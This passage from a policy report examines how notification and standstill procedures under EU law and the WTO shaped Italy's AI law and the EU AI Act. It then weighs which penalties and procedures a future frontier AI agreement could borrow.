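At that sitting, the rapporteurs, the two senators guiding the bill through committee, presented amendments. The Senate approved the bill nine days later, on 20 March. The lower house passed it with further changes on 25 June, by 136 votes to 94 with five abstentions, according to the Partito Democratico's *DDL sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2025). Liguori reports in *New Italian Legislation on Artificial Intelligence* that the Senate gave its final approval on 17 September.

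| Clause in the notified bill | Objection | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| "IA" label on AI-made content | Repeats the AI Act and goes beyond it | Deleted the article |
| Preference for data centres in Italy | Favours Italian sites; "critical data" is unclear | Changed "critical" to "strategic", and made the preference optional |
| Its own definitions of AI systems and models | Differ from the AI Act | Replaced them with references to the AI Act |
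| Duty to tell patients about the benefits of AI and its decision logic | Goes beyond the AI Act | Kept only a right to know that AI is in use |
| Limits on AI in the professions | Restrict even low-risk systems | Reworded them slightly |
| Two government agencies as AI authorities | Not fully independent | Kept both agencies |

The law allows authorities to prefer data centres in Italy, whereas the bill had provided that they should. Agrati considers this a weak improvement because the clause still invites officials to treat suppliers differently according to where they store data. Senators had proposed a more complete solution, which was to add the words "or of a member state of the European Union" after the reference to Italian territory (Burelli, 2025, *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*), but the Senate kept the preference for Italy.

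Parliament also added a general assurance that the law creates no duties beyond those in the AI Act (Article 3(5) of the text in Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). A company could cite this clause against an official who read the other articles strictly.

### Two accounts of the same opinion

Commentators disagree about how many of these objections were in the Commission's opinion. Burelli relies on an annex to the record of a parliamentary sitting on 11 November 2024 and concludes that the opinion covered only the articles on labelling and data centres. On this account, the Commission did not contest the bill's broad definition of an AI model, because a definition is not formally a technical rule.

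The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* describes a much wider opinion, which also covered the definitions, health care, the professions, the courts, the choice of authorities and the penalties. ADVANT Nctm and JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI laws, also list the definitions among the Commission's objections. *AI Watch* reports that Parliament changed the definitions after the Commission pointed out the mismatch.

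The wider account is probably right. Both law firms cite the opinion by its number, and Hogan Lovells reports specific advice, for example that Italy should limit "critical data" to matters of national security. The Senate's records also fit this account. The rapporteurs' amendments of 11 March dealt with the articles on definitions, health care, the professions, the courts, the authorities and the government's delegated powers, all of which appear in the Hogan Lovells summary.

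The two accounts could also be compatible. The Commission may have issued a detailed opinion on the two technical rules and added ordinary comments on the rest in the same document. If so, Italy rewrote several clauses in response to comments that could not delay the bill. That would suggest that a weaker procedure could also change drafts, although the Italian government would still have known that the Commission could go to court over those clauses later.

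### How much the Commission caused

Others in Italy wanted some of the same changes. Opposition senators proposed amendments to bring the bill into line with the AI Act, and one of them told the committee that many witnesses had asked for this. Confindustria, the main employers' federation, objected that the bill departed from the Act's risk categories and could impose excessive duties on harmless uses of AI. The data protection authority had commented on the original text in July and August 2024 (Stanzione, 2025, *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*). Any of these interventions might have been enough to change the definitions.

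Parliamentary records don't always show who was responsible for a change. Article 1 originally referred only to EU law in general, and a legal commentary, *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, attributes its improvement to an amendment from Parliament. But the rapporteurs, who both belonged to governing parties, had also proposed an amendment to that article. An amendment that formally comes from Parliament can still carry out what a ministry decided after reading the Commission's letter.

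The evidence is better for the labelling article. In the committee debate on 27 November, one senator wanted to extend the label to works of fiction, and another wanted AI providers to identify the sources their systems had learned from. Both proposals would have made the article stricter, yet the Senate deleted it. It was the only one of the bill's 26 original articles to be removed. According to Hogan Lovells, members of the government had stressed that the Commission's opinion had to be taken into account. In February 2025, before the vote, Burelli also predicted that Parliament would follow the Commission on both contested articles, which proved right about labelling but only partly right about data centres.

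Parliament also lost little by dropping the labelling rules, because the AI Act's own transparency rules would apply in Italy anyway. It conceded much less on the preference for Italian data centres, which no EU rule would replace. It also kept the two government agencies and the law itself, although Hogan Lovells suggested that withdrawing the bill would have been the easiest way to satisfy the Commission.

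### China's concern about the AI Act

China first raised its specific trade concern in March 2022, while the European Parliament and Council were still negotiating the AI Act. China raised eight points at first and fewer by the end. Da Fonseca Azevedo summarises the main exchanges from WTO records.

China asked the EU to narrow the definition of an AI system. The EU replied that it had kept the definition neutral between technologies so that it would last, and had drawn on the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. China later stopped asking. The EU rewrote the definition before adopting the Act, but Lachmann notes that it stayed broad, so the change was hardly a concession to China.

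The second dispute was over source code. The draft let the authorities that check products on the market demand access to it, and China wanted this power removed. The EU answered that an authority would have to give reasons and could ask only when it needed the code to check a high-risk system. The adopted Act keeps the power but adds the condition that officials must first have exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient. This moved the text slightly in China's direction, but European companies had the same interest in protecting their code, so the change is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

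From November 2022, China also questioned the conformity assessments, the checks a system must pass before sale, and the size of the penalties. The EU replied that providers would follow the assessments required by existing product laws, and that the fines were modelled on its data protection law. Between proposal and adoption, the highest fine rose from 6% to 7% of a company's global turnover, while the maximum for most other breaches fell from 4% to 3%. These figures don't show whether China's comments had any effect.

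Lachmann concludes that the EU used the exchange to explain its draft to others and took little from them. He compares this with an earlier finding that trade concerns about REACH, the EU's chemicals law, contributed at most to secondary and technical amendments, while the EU's internal process settled the rest. Da Fonseca Azevedo calls the committee's discussions of the AI Act superficial because members raised important questions without exploring them in depth or proposing technical solutions. She adds that members also hold bilateral talks that leave no public record. China may therefore have had more influence than the minutes show.

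Explanations have some value even when the draft doesn't change. A Chinese exporter that read the EU's answer on source code would know that an authority could not demand its code without giving reasons. Other governments could use the answer when drafting their own rules. But an explanation makes two laws more consistent only if somebody then changes one of them.

### Why Italy changed more than the EU did

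The Commission could compare Italy's bill with the AI Act, which the EU had already adopted and Italy was bound to follow, and point out that the bill's labelling article overlapped with Article 50. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a national law generally may not restate it, even accurately. A restatement could lead officials to treat the matter as purely Italian, and Agrati expects that they would tend to apply the national text first because it is more familiar. Such repetition is common, and the Commission's report on 2014 and 2015 lists it among the drafting faults found in notified rules.

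Even this comparison left room for argument. Hogan Lovells treats the AI Act as leaving member states no freedom to add to it, while Burelli thinks this is less clear because the Act leaves them a good deal of discretion. But both were interpreting the same law, and a court could decide between them.

China could cite no adopted AI law that bound the EU, so it had to argue from general trade principles, such as the rule that a regulation should restrict trade no more than necessary. The most relevant international text, the OECD's definition, supported the EU's position.

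The Commission could also take Italy to the Court of Justice, which can order a state to change its law and later fine it for refusing. China could make no comparable threat. The WTO can hear disputes, but the AI Act was still a draft when China objected, and a later case would have had to overcome the doubt about whether the Act regulates goods. Lachmann suggests that governments may also hold back from litigation over digital rules because they want to keep similar policies themselves. China also regulates AI, and a ruling that limited the EU's powers could limit China's too.

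The political stakes were also different. The EU had promoted the AI Act worldwide as an expression of its values, and Lachmann argues that governments rarely change such laws because of a complaint in a technical committee. Italy was similarly attached to its own law, which Burelli considers superfluous and mainly political in purpose. The EU and Italy made most of their concessions on details and kept the provisions they cared about.

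Two cases can't show how much each of these differences mattered. But an agreement on frontier AI that covered both the EU and China would start without a common AI law or a shared court that could order a member to change its draft, so its members would be closer to China's position than to the Commission's.

### Digital trade concerns at the WTO

Lachmann examined whether other digital concerns turned out the same way. He started with the 28 concerns that the WTO's database classified under cybersecurity, AI or connected devices. He then searched by keyword and read the results, keeping concerns about what a product's software or data does and excluding those solely about hardware, testing arrangements or missing notifications. By the summer of 2025 he had found 47 concerns in the TBT Committee, 25 of them raised since 2020, and 12 more in other WTO bodies.

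China, the EU or the United States took part in all but one of the 47 concerns, while smaller developing countries hardly took part. China defended its measures 19 times, the EU 16 times and the United States only three times. Lachmann connects the low US figure with the country's reluctance to pass comprehensive rules. The United States raised 25 concerns, China 21, the EU 18 and Japan 17. These figures overlap because several members can raise the same concern. China raised 14 of the 16 concerns about EU measures.

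Some of these concerns have lasted for many years. Between 2017 and November 2025, members raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times. They raised another concern, about Chinese information security rules, 37 times between 2011 and 2023. In June 2018, when three such concerns came up, members mostly referred back to what they had said at the previous meeting, and China did the same.

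Repeating a complaint obliges the other government to keep defending its measure in public. It also lets the complaining government show its own industry that it is doing something, at far less cost than a formal dispute.

Comments had some success. China announced in 2020 that it had abandoned a planned regulation on information technology in the insurance industry. Members raised India's telecommunications rules 30 times between 2010 and 2020, and Lachmann thinks this may have contributed to India's repeated postponements. Governments complained about Viet Nam's cybersecurity measures for years, but several times acknowledged that its answers were constructive.

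Lachmann worked mainly from published minutes, which record diplomats' official statements but not what officials agreed privately. It is often hard to tell from them whether a question is a request for information or a polite accusation. With only 47 cases, he describes tendencies rather than estimating a success rate. His sample also overrepresents security and technology rivalry, where governments are probably least willing to compromise. But frontier AI laws involve the same governments and many of the same security concerns, so these cases are a better guide to them than cases about food labels would be.

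In May 2026, China objected at the WTO to the EU's planned revision of its Cybersecurity Act, which would let the EU designate certain countries as cybersecurity risks (Feng, 2026, *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*). The Third World Network reports that China also raised the revision in the Council for Trade in Services, where it criticized the use of "non-technical risks" across 18 sectors. A procedure that collected all objections to a draft AI law in a single file would at least spare the notifying state from answering the same complaint in several places.

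### How often objections succeed

Success rates differ widely between WTO committees, mostly because the committees keep records differently. The figures below come from Lachmann's account of the WTO database and a November 2025 Secretariat report.

| WTO body | Resolved | Partly resolved | Share of all concerns, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT Committee | 12 | 13 | 3% |
| Committee on food safety and animal and plant health | 271 | 76 | 56% |
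| Council for Trade in Goods | 28 | 69 | 43% |

Governments are recorded as settling more than half of their disagreements about food but only 3% of those about other products. The true rates are very unlikely to differ this much, because the 3% figure mostly reflects missing records. None of the 25 concerns behind that figure is among Lachmann's digital ones. The figure for the Council for Trade in Goods comes from members' own reports, and in nine of those cases the government whose measure was at issue had not confirmed the result.

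Researchers have tried to fill the gap by counting a concern as resolved if nobody has raised it for two years, or about six meetings. The economists and lawyers who proposed this test admitted that the cut-off was arbitrary. For example, the test would have wrongly counted as resolved a concern about India's rules for testing telecommunications equipment, which no member raised from 2021 until March 2025, when China raised it again.

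A concern marked "resolved" did not necessarily lead to an amendment. The government that raised it may have accepted an explanation, a postponement or a promise to apply the rule leniently. To measure how comments affect drafts, a researcher would have to compare the notified text with the adopted one and find out who asked for each change.

The EU procedure should be easier to study, because governments must answer a detailed opinion and are supposed to send the adopted text to the Commission. According to the European Parliament's summary of one of the Commission's reports, governments replied to an average of 79% of the Commission's detailed opinions, and discussions followed to remove conflicts with EU law and avoid infringement proceedings. But a reply may accept the objection, reject it or promise to consider it, so this figure does not measure how often governments amend or withdraw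 their drafts.

The official figures include the number of opinions but not how many led to an amendment or a withdrawal. An independent count is difficult because many drafts have no final text on file, and the drafts that do have one may not be typical. A government that had ignored an objection would have some reason to delay sending the final text.

Even with a complete file, it would be hard to establish whether comments caused a change to the draft. The Commission may object to clauses that were already likely to fail, and ministries may include demands they expect to give up. Both would make comments look more effective than they are. Ministries may also remove doubtful clauses before notification because they know the Commission will read the draft, which would make comments look less effective than they are.

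A better study would compare clauses within the same bill. If governments regularly changed the clauses that drew objections and left similar ones alone, that would be fairly good evidence of an effect. Italy's bill roughly fits this pattern, since it kept most of its structure and lost only the labelling article. But one bill is far too small a sample, and the disagreement about what the opinion covered makes it unclear which clauses drew objections.

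### Who comments, and what they ask for

Formally, most objections come from governments and the Commission, but companies often supply the reason for them. Companies know which definitions will cover their products and have staff who can read a long draft. Lachmann describes the private sector as strongly committed to the WTO's transparency work. Several of China's digital concerns were about restrictions on Chinese suppliers of 5G equipment such as Huawei.

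Industry groups also use the EU procedure to challenge national laws. In *Italian Piracy Shield and Copyright Law Amendments* (2025), CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet firms, complained to the Commission about two Italian intellectual property laws that had not gone through the procedure. It argued that both conflicted with EU law and that skipping notification had removed an important check.

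Comments from companies can improve a draft. A developer may know that its engineers can't reconstruct a security breach within 24 hours, or that a definition of model weights leaves out a smaller model copied from the original. A ministry may have no other way to learn this before it legislates.

Most of the comments in these two cases, however, asked for less regulation. All four of China's main points would have made the AI Act lighter or narrower. Nearly all of the Commission's reported objections would have removed something Italy had added to EU law. Agrati finds that the Senate's changes on the professions and the courts also tended to make the text more permissive. The clear exception was the Commission's demand for independent AI authorities, which would have strengthened supervision. Italy did not follow it, although an opposition senator had also proposed a new independent authority.

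This is partly because the grounds for objection in trade procedures favour complaints about barriers. It also depends on who can organise. A strict reporting rule puts costs on a few developers, each of which can brief several governments. The same rule makes harm less likely for a very large number of people, many of them abroad, but trade ministries do not usually represent them. If members of a frontier AI agreement copied the existing channels, they should expect the same companies to comment on nearly every draft, sometimes through more than one government.

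One remedy would be to accept comments from safety researchers, AI safety institutes and civil society groups on the same terms as those from companies, and to publish them all with the sender's name. Governments could also be required to disclose when they pass on a company's wording. Disclosure wouldn't stop lobbying, but it would let a ministry see when five apparently separate objections came from one developer. Some comments would need to stay confidential, such as those describing a security weakness.

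### What a comment should oblige a state to do

A state can easily meet a duty to "take comments into account" without changing its draft, but a duty to accept them would give foreign governments and companies a veto, which few legislatures would tolerate. An agreement could instead require the notifying state to answer each objection in writing, clause by clause, before adopting the law, and to state whether it had changed the text and why.

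Objections should also have to meet a standard. The Commission's opinion on labelling was effective partly because it named a specific article of an existing law. A frontier AI agreement could require an objecting state to identify the clause, explain the conflict or danger, and propose other wording. Instead of saying only that a definition is too broad, for example, the state would explain that it covers a model its own law exempts and propose a definition that excludes that model. A state should also be able to object, on the same terms, that a draft is too weak.

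If an answer did not settle the matter, the two governments could ask a neutral official to help. The WTO committee on food safety and animal and plant health has had such a procedure since 2014. Members can hold consultations under a facilitator, with deadlines and a final report, according to da Fonseca Azevedo, who considers this more structured and transparent than raising an ordinary trade concern. The facilitator cannot change the draft, but the report could record what each side offered.

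The receiving body should keep the notified draft, the objections, the answers and the adopted text in one public file, with the changes marked. With a few dozen drafts a year, a small staff could do this. After several years, researchers could count how many objections led to amendments. They could also check whether comments from companies led to amendments more often than those from safety researchers, and whether states changed substantial duties or only definitions and deadlines.

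## What happens when a state does not notify or wait

A government can break the EU procedure by never sending its draft, or by adopting the rule before the standstill ends. In both cases, a company can ask a national court not to apply the rule. If a WTO member breaks the equivalent duties, its rule stays in force, and only another government can complain.

### Burglar alarms and olive oil

The EU directive contains no penalty for failing to notify; the penalty comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *CIA Security International SA v Signalson SA and Securitel SPRL* (1996). CIA Security, a Belgian maker of burglar alarms, sued two Belgian rivals for claiming that its Andromède alarm did not meet Belgian requirements. A 1991 decree, which Belgium had never notified, required manufacturers to get approval by putting their equipment through tests for false alarms and tampering,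 among other things. The rivals asked the court in Liège to stop CIA Security selling the alarm because it lacked this approval.

The Court held that national courts had to refuse to apply the decree, so the rivals could not use it against CIA Security. It reasoned that the directive exists to catch trade barriers before they take effect, and that this control works better if a government cannot enforce a rule it failed to notify. The Court rejected the argument by Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom that the directive created duties only between governments and the Commission, and that a breach therefore could not affect a lawsuit between companies.

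In *Unilever Italia* (2000), the European Court of Justice extended the penalty to governments that notify but don't wait. Italy's parliament was considering a law on labelling the origin of olive oil, and Italy notified the bill on 4 May 1998 at the Commission's request. On 23 July the Commission announced that it would write a common rule, which prolonged the standstill until May 1999. Italy's president and ministers signed the law on 3 August anyway, and it took effect on 30 August.

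A month later, Unilever delivered 648 litres of olive oil to Central Food, which refused to pay the 5.3 million lire (about €2,750) because the labels did not comply with the new law. Italy and Denmark argued from the settled principle that a directive cannot impose duties on a private party. The Court answered that this directive imposed none. It only made the Italian labelling law inapplicable in the case, and national law would decide who owed what. Central Food could therefore no longer rely on the labelling law to refuse payment, even though the law had been in force and it had followed it.

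Private litigants became the main enforcers of the procedure for commercial reasons. CIA Security wanted to sell an alarm in Belgium and Unilever wanted to be paid in Italy, and neither had any particular interest in how those countries notified their laws. But a company that faces a fine or a lost sale has a good reason to look for the rule in TRIS, and it can point out a missing entry in any national court.

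The Commission can also sue a government, but this is slow and can fail. In 2021 Hungary imposed a charge on large sellers of sand, gravel and cement of 90% of the amount by which their prices exceeded an official price. The Commission sent its first formal letter in April 2022, and the European Court of Justice ruled in *European Commission v Hungary* in January 2026. The Court found the charge unlawful because it restricted foreign companies' freedom to do business in Hungary. But it rejected the complaint about notification because the Commission had not explained how the measure met each part of the directive's definition.

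The closest precedent for frontier AI is *VG Media* (2019), which concerned whether a large technology company could avoid a digital law because the government had not notified it. A German collecting society had sued Google under that law for using extracts from newspapers and magazines. The Court held that if the law was aimed specifically at online services, Germany should have notified it, and Google could use that failure as a defence.

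### What the penalty does not reach

In *Lemmens* (1998), a driver charged with drink-driving argued that the court could not use his breath test because the government had not notified its rules on breath-analysis equipment. The Court of Justice allowed the evidence. The government could not use those rules to keep a different device off the market, but the police could still use a device that complied with them. By the same reasoning, if a government failed to notify its specification for model-testing software, a developer probably could not have the test results excluded.

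Other rulings in the European Commission's collection limit the penalty further. Only the clauses that are technical regulations become unenforceable. National law determines what happens to a contract that depended on an unenforceable clause. A company that lost money because of the breach has no right to compensation under EU law.

The European Court of Justice has been stricter about attempts to get round the standstill. Italy notified a decree restricting plastic shopping bags on 12 March 2013 and adopted it six days later, with a clause delaying its entry into force until the EU procedure had ended successfully. The Court rejected this approach in *Papier Mettler Italia* in December 2023. The published decree could already affect trade, it left companies uncertain about the law, and Italy had adopted it too early to consider the objections from the Netherlands, Sweden and the United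 Kingdom. If an AI agreement is meant to let legislatures vote on a law during the standstill and delay its effect, it should therefore permit this expressly.

The same judgment shows that the penalty depends on the kind of duty a government has broken. Italy also had to notify the decree under a separate directive on packaging. That directive required Italy only to inform the Commission and set up no procedure for reviewing drafts, so failing to notify under it did not make the decree unenforceable. The EU's notification and standstill directive did not state the consequences of a breach, and judges supplied a penalty that three governments opposed. An AI agreement should state those consequences in its text.

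National courts can go further than the Court of Justice requires and annul a rule for everyone, instead of only refusing to apply it in the case at hand. Bassotto (2024), in *Ban on Plastic Packaging for Fruits and Vegetables in France*, reports that France's Council of State annulled a 2023 decree on such packaging after two trade associations challenged it. The Commission had asked France to wait until December 2023 because the EU was negotiating its own packaging rules, but France had not waited.

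Under a different EU law, the e-Commerce Directive, failing to notify has a narrower effect. The European Court of Justice's *Information society services* (2026), a press release on a June ruling, concerns French age checks for pornographic websites. France can impose the checks on a provider based in another member state, but except in urgent cases it must first ask that state to act, and then notify it and the Commission. If France skipped these required steps, it could not apply the checks to that provider, but it could still apply them to French providers.

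### Three months too few for clove cigarettes

The main WTO case on waiting periods arose from a US tobacco law that banned clove cigarettes, many of which came from Indonesia, but allowed menthol ones, which were mostly American. According to the US trade representative's page *Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes*, the president signed the law on 22 June 2009 and Indonesia complained on 7 April 2010. The ban took effect three months after the signing.

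A WTO panel found in 2011 that the United States had discriminated against Indonesian cigarettes, failed to notify the draft properly and left too little time before the ban took effect. On appeal, the United States argued that three months was reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* explains that the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, accepted a 2001 ministerial decision in favour of six months as an agreement among members about what "reasonable" normally means, though not as a binding interpretation of the treaty. The United States lost because it had not shown that waiting six months would have defeated the purpose of the ban.

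Winning on this point gave Indonesia almost nothing. A six-month wait from signature would have ended on 22 December 2009, more than three months before Indonesia complained. WTO rulings require a government to correct its law for the future but don't award damages for the past, and by 2012 there was no waiting period left to extend. Other waiting periods would usually also end before anyone could get a ruling.

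The ban stayed in force. WTO rulings bind governments, but American and EU courts will not normally set aside a law because it conflicts with one. An Indonesian manufacturer therefore could not rely on the WTO breach in an American court, as CIA Security relied on Belgium's failure to notify in the Liège court.

If the losing government refuses to comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports up to the value of the trade the winner has lost. Indonesia asked because the discrimination against clove cigarettes was continuing. USTR's *United States* (2014) is the American opening statement to the arbitrators in March of that year. The two governments then settled. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Indonesia v. United States*, the American concessions included a promise not to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably against Indonesian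 cigars and cigarillos.

Retaliatory tariffs would be a poor remedy when a state fails to notify others of an AI law. If a state adopted a testing rule without notifying it and foreign developers passed the tests within a month, the lost trade might be close to zero. Other governments would still have lost their chance to correct the rule, and tariffs wouldn't compensate them for that.

### Appeals that no one can hear

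Indonesia would probably not reach the retaliation stage today, because the Appellate Body no longer has enough members to hear cases. The United States has blocked appointments to it since 2017. Ravi Kanth (2026) reports in *Trade* that on 23 June 2026 the United States blocked a request from 130 members to fill the vacancies, the 98th time it had blocked such a request.

A government that loses before a WTO panel can still appeal. The other members can't adopt the panel's report until the appeal ends, which it never will. The ruling therefore does not become binding, and the winner can't ask to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* gives a recent example, in which the United States appealed a panel ruling on its clean-energy tax credits.

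The WTO does not seem close to repairing its dispute settlement system. Lari-Williams writes in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* that the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 reduced dispute settlement reform to a "footnote". In April, the Third World Network reported that the United States did not believe even a reformed system would be viable.

Around 60 WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, according to *After Yaoundé*, published by the German research institute IDOS. The EU and China both take part, so either could still obtain a final ruling against the other over an AI law. The United States does not, so it could block a ruling against a federal or Californian law by appealing.

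### A developer that escapes a safety duty

Suppose a country adopts a law in 2027 that requires developers to test frontier models before release, and the responsible ministry forgets to notify it. In 2029 the regulator fines a developer for releasing an untested model, and the developer's lawyers discover that the law was never notified. Under the EU rule, a court would have to cancel the fine.

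The main argument for accepting this risk is that the penalty works without an international inspectorate, because developers have money at stake and will check whether every law that binds them was notified. After one government lost a major case, ministries everywhere would put notification on their checklists. The penalty is also easy to avoid, because a government only has to send the draft on time and wait. If it forgets, it can notify the rule and adopt it again, as Belgium did with its alarm decree. Other laws would still apply to the developer, including any duties that the government had notified.

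But the public would bear the risk of an untested model, although it had no part in the ministry's mistake. A shop that sells an unapproved burglar alarm for a year does limited harm, whereas one release of a dangerous model might do damage that no later law could undo. Correcting the mistake can also be slow. Belgium notified its replacement decree in February 1993 but did not adopt it until March 1994.

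The United Kingdom raised a version of this objection in *CIA Security*, warning that the penalty would leave gaps in the law, which would be serious where the rules concerned safety. The Court replied that a government could use the urgent procedure. That procedure helps a government that knows it must notify and is in a hurry, but not one that has forgotten to notify or has wrongly concluded that its rule is outside the directive. With frontier AI, such mistakes would be common at first because the definitions would be new.

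The EU penalty also gives a developer that notices the missing notification in 2027 a reason to keep quiet until the regulator fines it. Developers would challenge only laws that restrict them. If a government repealed a testing duty without notifying the repeal, no developer would sue to restore the duty, so the penalty would do little about a race to loosen rules.

A time limit would remove the worst of these problems. If developers could object to a missing notification only within, say, six months of a law's publication, the ministry would find out early and the law would be safe from that objection afterwards. But courts would still have to apply an international agreement against their own legislature's laws. EU courts do this routinely. In the United States, Congress would have to give judges that power by statute, and few other legislatures would choose to do so.

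On balance, the EU penalty is too severe for duties meant to prevent catastrophic harm. It suits most of the product rules that governments notify to the European Commission, because their temporary absence does little damage.

### Milder penalties

Four milder penalties would leave the safety duties in force. They differ in who would notice the breach and who would pay for it.

| Penalty | How a breach would show itself | Who would bear the cost |
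|---|---|---|
| Public register of breaches | Someone finds an adopted law with no notification, or with an adoption date inside the standstill, and the register lists it | The government, through embarrassment |
| Loss of the right to object | The state objects to another member's draft, and the standstill on that draft does not get longer | The government, and sometimes members that would have benefited from its objection |
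| Loss of recognition for audits | A developer presents an audit report abroad, and the foreign regulator asks for a new audit | Developers audited in that state |
| Suspension of trade-related clauses | A foreign developer refuses to comply with such a clause, and a court or regulator supports it | The government and any domestic companies that the clause protected |

A register would cost little to run, and it could cover unnotified repeals, which private lawsuits would miss. But governments can tolerate embarrassment, as continuing complaints about missing WTO notifications suggest. A register would mostly be useful for providing the evidence that the other penalties depend on.

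Losing the right to object is a fairer penalty, since a state that hides its own drafts has a weak claim to delay other states' drafts. The state should lose only the power to lengthen a standstill. It should still be able to comment, because its comments might warn the others about a real flaw. A state could get round the penalty by asking a close ally to object on its behalf, and the penalty would have little effect on a state that seldom objects.

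The audit penalty would be more severe, provided that members had already agreed to accept each other's audits. Each additional audit could cost a developer money and delay a release, so developers would press their own government to notify on time. Rejecting all of a state's audits would be unfair to companies that had done nothing wrong, and would make regulators repeat sound audits. A narrower penalty would cover only audits carried out under the law that the state had failed to notify. Other governments could reasonably decline to rely on a testing standard they had no chance to examine.

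Suspending trade-related clauses comes closest to the existing EU penalty. Italy, for example, could lose its proposed preference for domestic data centres without making anyone less safe. A duty to test before release is harder to classify, because it protects the public but also keeps non-compliant models off the market. The agreement should therefore list the clauses open to suspension, such as preferences for local suppliers, requirements to store data in the country and higher fees for foreign developers. Testing, incident reporting and security duties would stay in force even when they restricted trade.

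A workable agreement could start with the register and give a state 30 days to notify a law late. The law would stay in force while other governments commented, and the state would have to answer them in writing. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its power to lengthen other standstills, and other members would stop recognising audits under that law, until it had notified the law and answered the comments. A second breach within two years should trigger both penalties immediately, so that late notification did not become routine. Members could also add the suspension of trade-related clauses if their courts would enforce it.

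These penalties would probably be enough for a careless ministry, but they would be much weaker against a large state that broke the rules deliberately. If most frontier developers were based in one country, other governments would hesitate to reject its audits because their own companies and public services would want the models. The EU penalty avoids this problem because a judge in Milan can disapply an Italian law without weighing Italy's importance to the other member states.

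## Choosing the members, the receiving body and the link to common rules

After waiting three months, a government can still adopt a law that differs from every other member's. In the EU procedure, the Commission can sometimes extend this delay while the EU writes one rule for all its members. A frontier AI agreement would have no common legislature, so its members would need another way to agree on a shared text. Their options depend on who joins and who receives the drafts.

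### How the EU uses the wait

Under Article 6(3) of the European Union directive, a notifying state must wait 12 months if the Commission announces that it intends to propose or adopt a common rule on the subject. That paragraph does not apply to rules on services. Article 6(4) imposes the same wait, for both products and services, if the Commission finds that a proposal already before the Parliament and Council covers the subject. In both cases the Commission must make its announcement within three months of receiving the draft.

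Article 6(5) extends either wait to 18 months if the Council, which represents the member governments, adopts its first-reading position in the meantime. A state may have to hold back a rule on services for 18 months, but only if the Commission has already made a proposal. The wait ends early if the Commission abandons its plan or withdraws its proposal. It also ends when the EU adopts the common rule, and the state must then legislate within that rule.

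Because of the exclusion in Article 6(3), the Commission could not delay a national law on a cloud-hosted model merely by announcing a plan. An AI agreement should copy this safeguard, since a plan is easy to announce and may never be carried out.

Even 18 months is short for EU lawmaking, so the block works best when a common rule is nearly finished. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council gave its final approval in May 2024. If a member state had notified a conflicting AI law in May 2021, the block would have ended in May 2022, two years before that approval.

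The directive's standing committee is a less prominent feature but would be easier to copy. It is made up of national officials, chaired by the Commission, and meets at least twice a year. It can tell the Commission where a common rule seems necessary, or propose that the states concerned first try to agree on suitable measures among themselves. Suppose Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom notified incident-reporting rules in the same year, with deadlines of 24, 48 and 72 hours. A similar committee could ask the three governments to agree on one deadline before any of them legislated.

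An AI agreement could extend the standstill by up to three months for such talks. The extension should end as soon as the talks fail, or a government that disliked a draft could keep negotiating just to delay it.

### International standards in place of a legislature

The WTO cannot write product rules for its members, so it relies on standards that other organisations write. Article 2.4 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete. A member can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for the member's aim. In a dispute over the labelling of sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body took "ineffective" to mean that the standard would not achieve the aim, and "inappropriate" to mean that it was not specially suited to it.

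Article 2.5 rewards governments for following international standards. If a regulation follows the relevant standard and pursues one of the treaty's listed aims, such as safety or national security, WTO judges presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complaining government can try to prove otherwise. The panel that ruled on Australia's plain tobacco packaging held that a regulation must be closely connected to the standard to earn this presumption, so borrowing a few parts is not enough.

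The treaty does not list approved standards bodies. It only requires that a standards body's membership be open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member. The main candidate for AI is SC 42, a joint committee of two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC. By August 2025 it had published 37 standards and was working on 47 more. Da Fonseca Azevedo describes its work on terminology, risk management and testing, and singles out ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems and lets outside auditors certify that it does.

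A frontier AI law could use ISO/IEC 42001 for the parts of a safety framework that concern responsibilities and record-keeping. The standard would help much less in deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, or how soon a developer must report stolen weights. Two companies certified under it could accept very different levels of risk.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) finds other drawbacks in the ISO and IEC process. The committee responds to proposals from its members instead of setting its own agenda, it usually revises standards only every five years, and readers have to pay for most of them. The paper recommends involving the government institutes that test advanced models, and matches different groups of countries to different standards:

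- Safety thresholds would suit the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, ten mostly rich democracies and the EU, because thresholds reflect how much risk a society accepts.
- Plans for responding to incidents would suit a group that included both the United States and China.
- Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, would suit a global group.

This division is sensible, but it fits badly with WTO law. A threshold set by a closed group would probably not count as an international standard, so a country that adopted it would get no presumption in its favour. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by naming its own reference texts and having notifying states mark where their rules deviate from them.

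Agreeing on those texts would be hard even among people who want strict rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found suggested compute thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. It would be easier to begin with a shared incident form.

The members could also make their laws easier to compare without making them the same. Faveri and colleagues want international organisations to produce "crosswalks", tables that show which requirements in different regimes correspond to each other. They fear that incompatible practices will become entrenched if this work waits. A body that received every draft could update its crosswalk before the law passed, so a ministry could see, for example, that its draft would add a fourth definition of a serious incident.

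### Telecoms regulators and the Commission's veto

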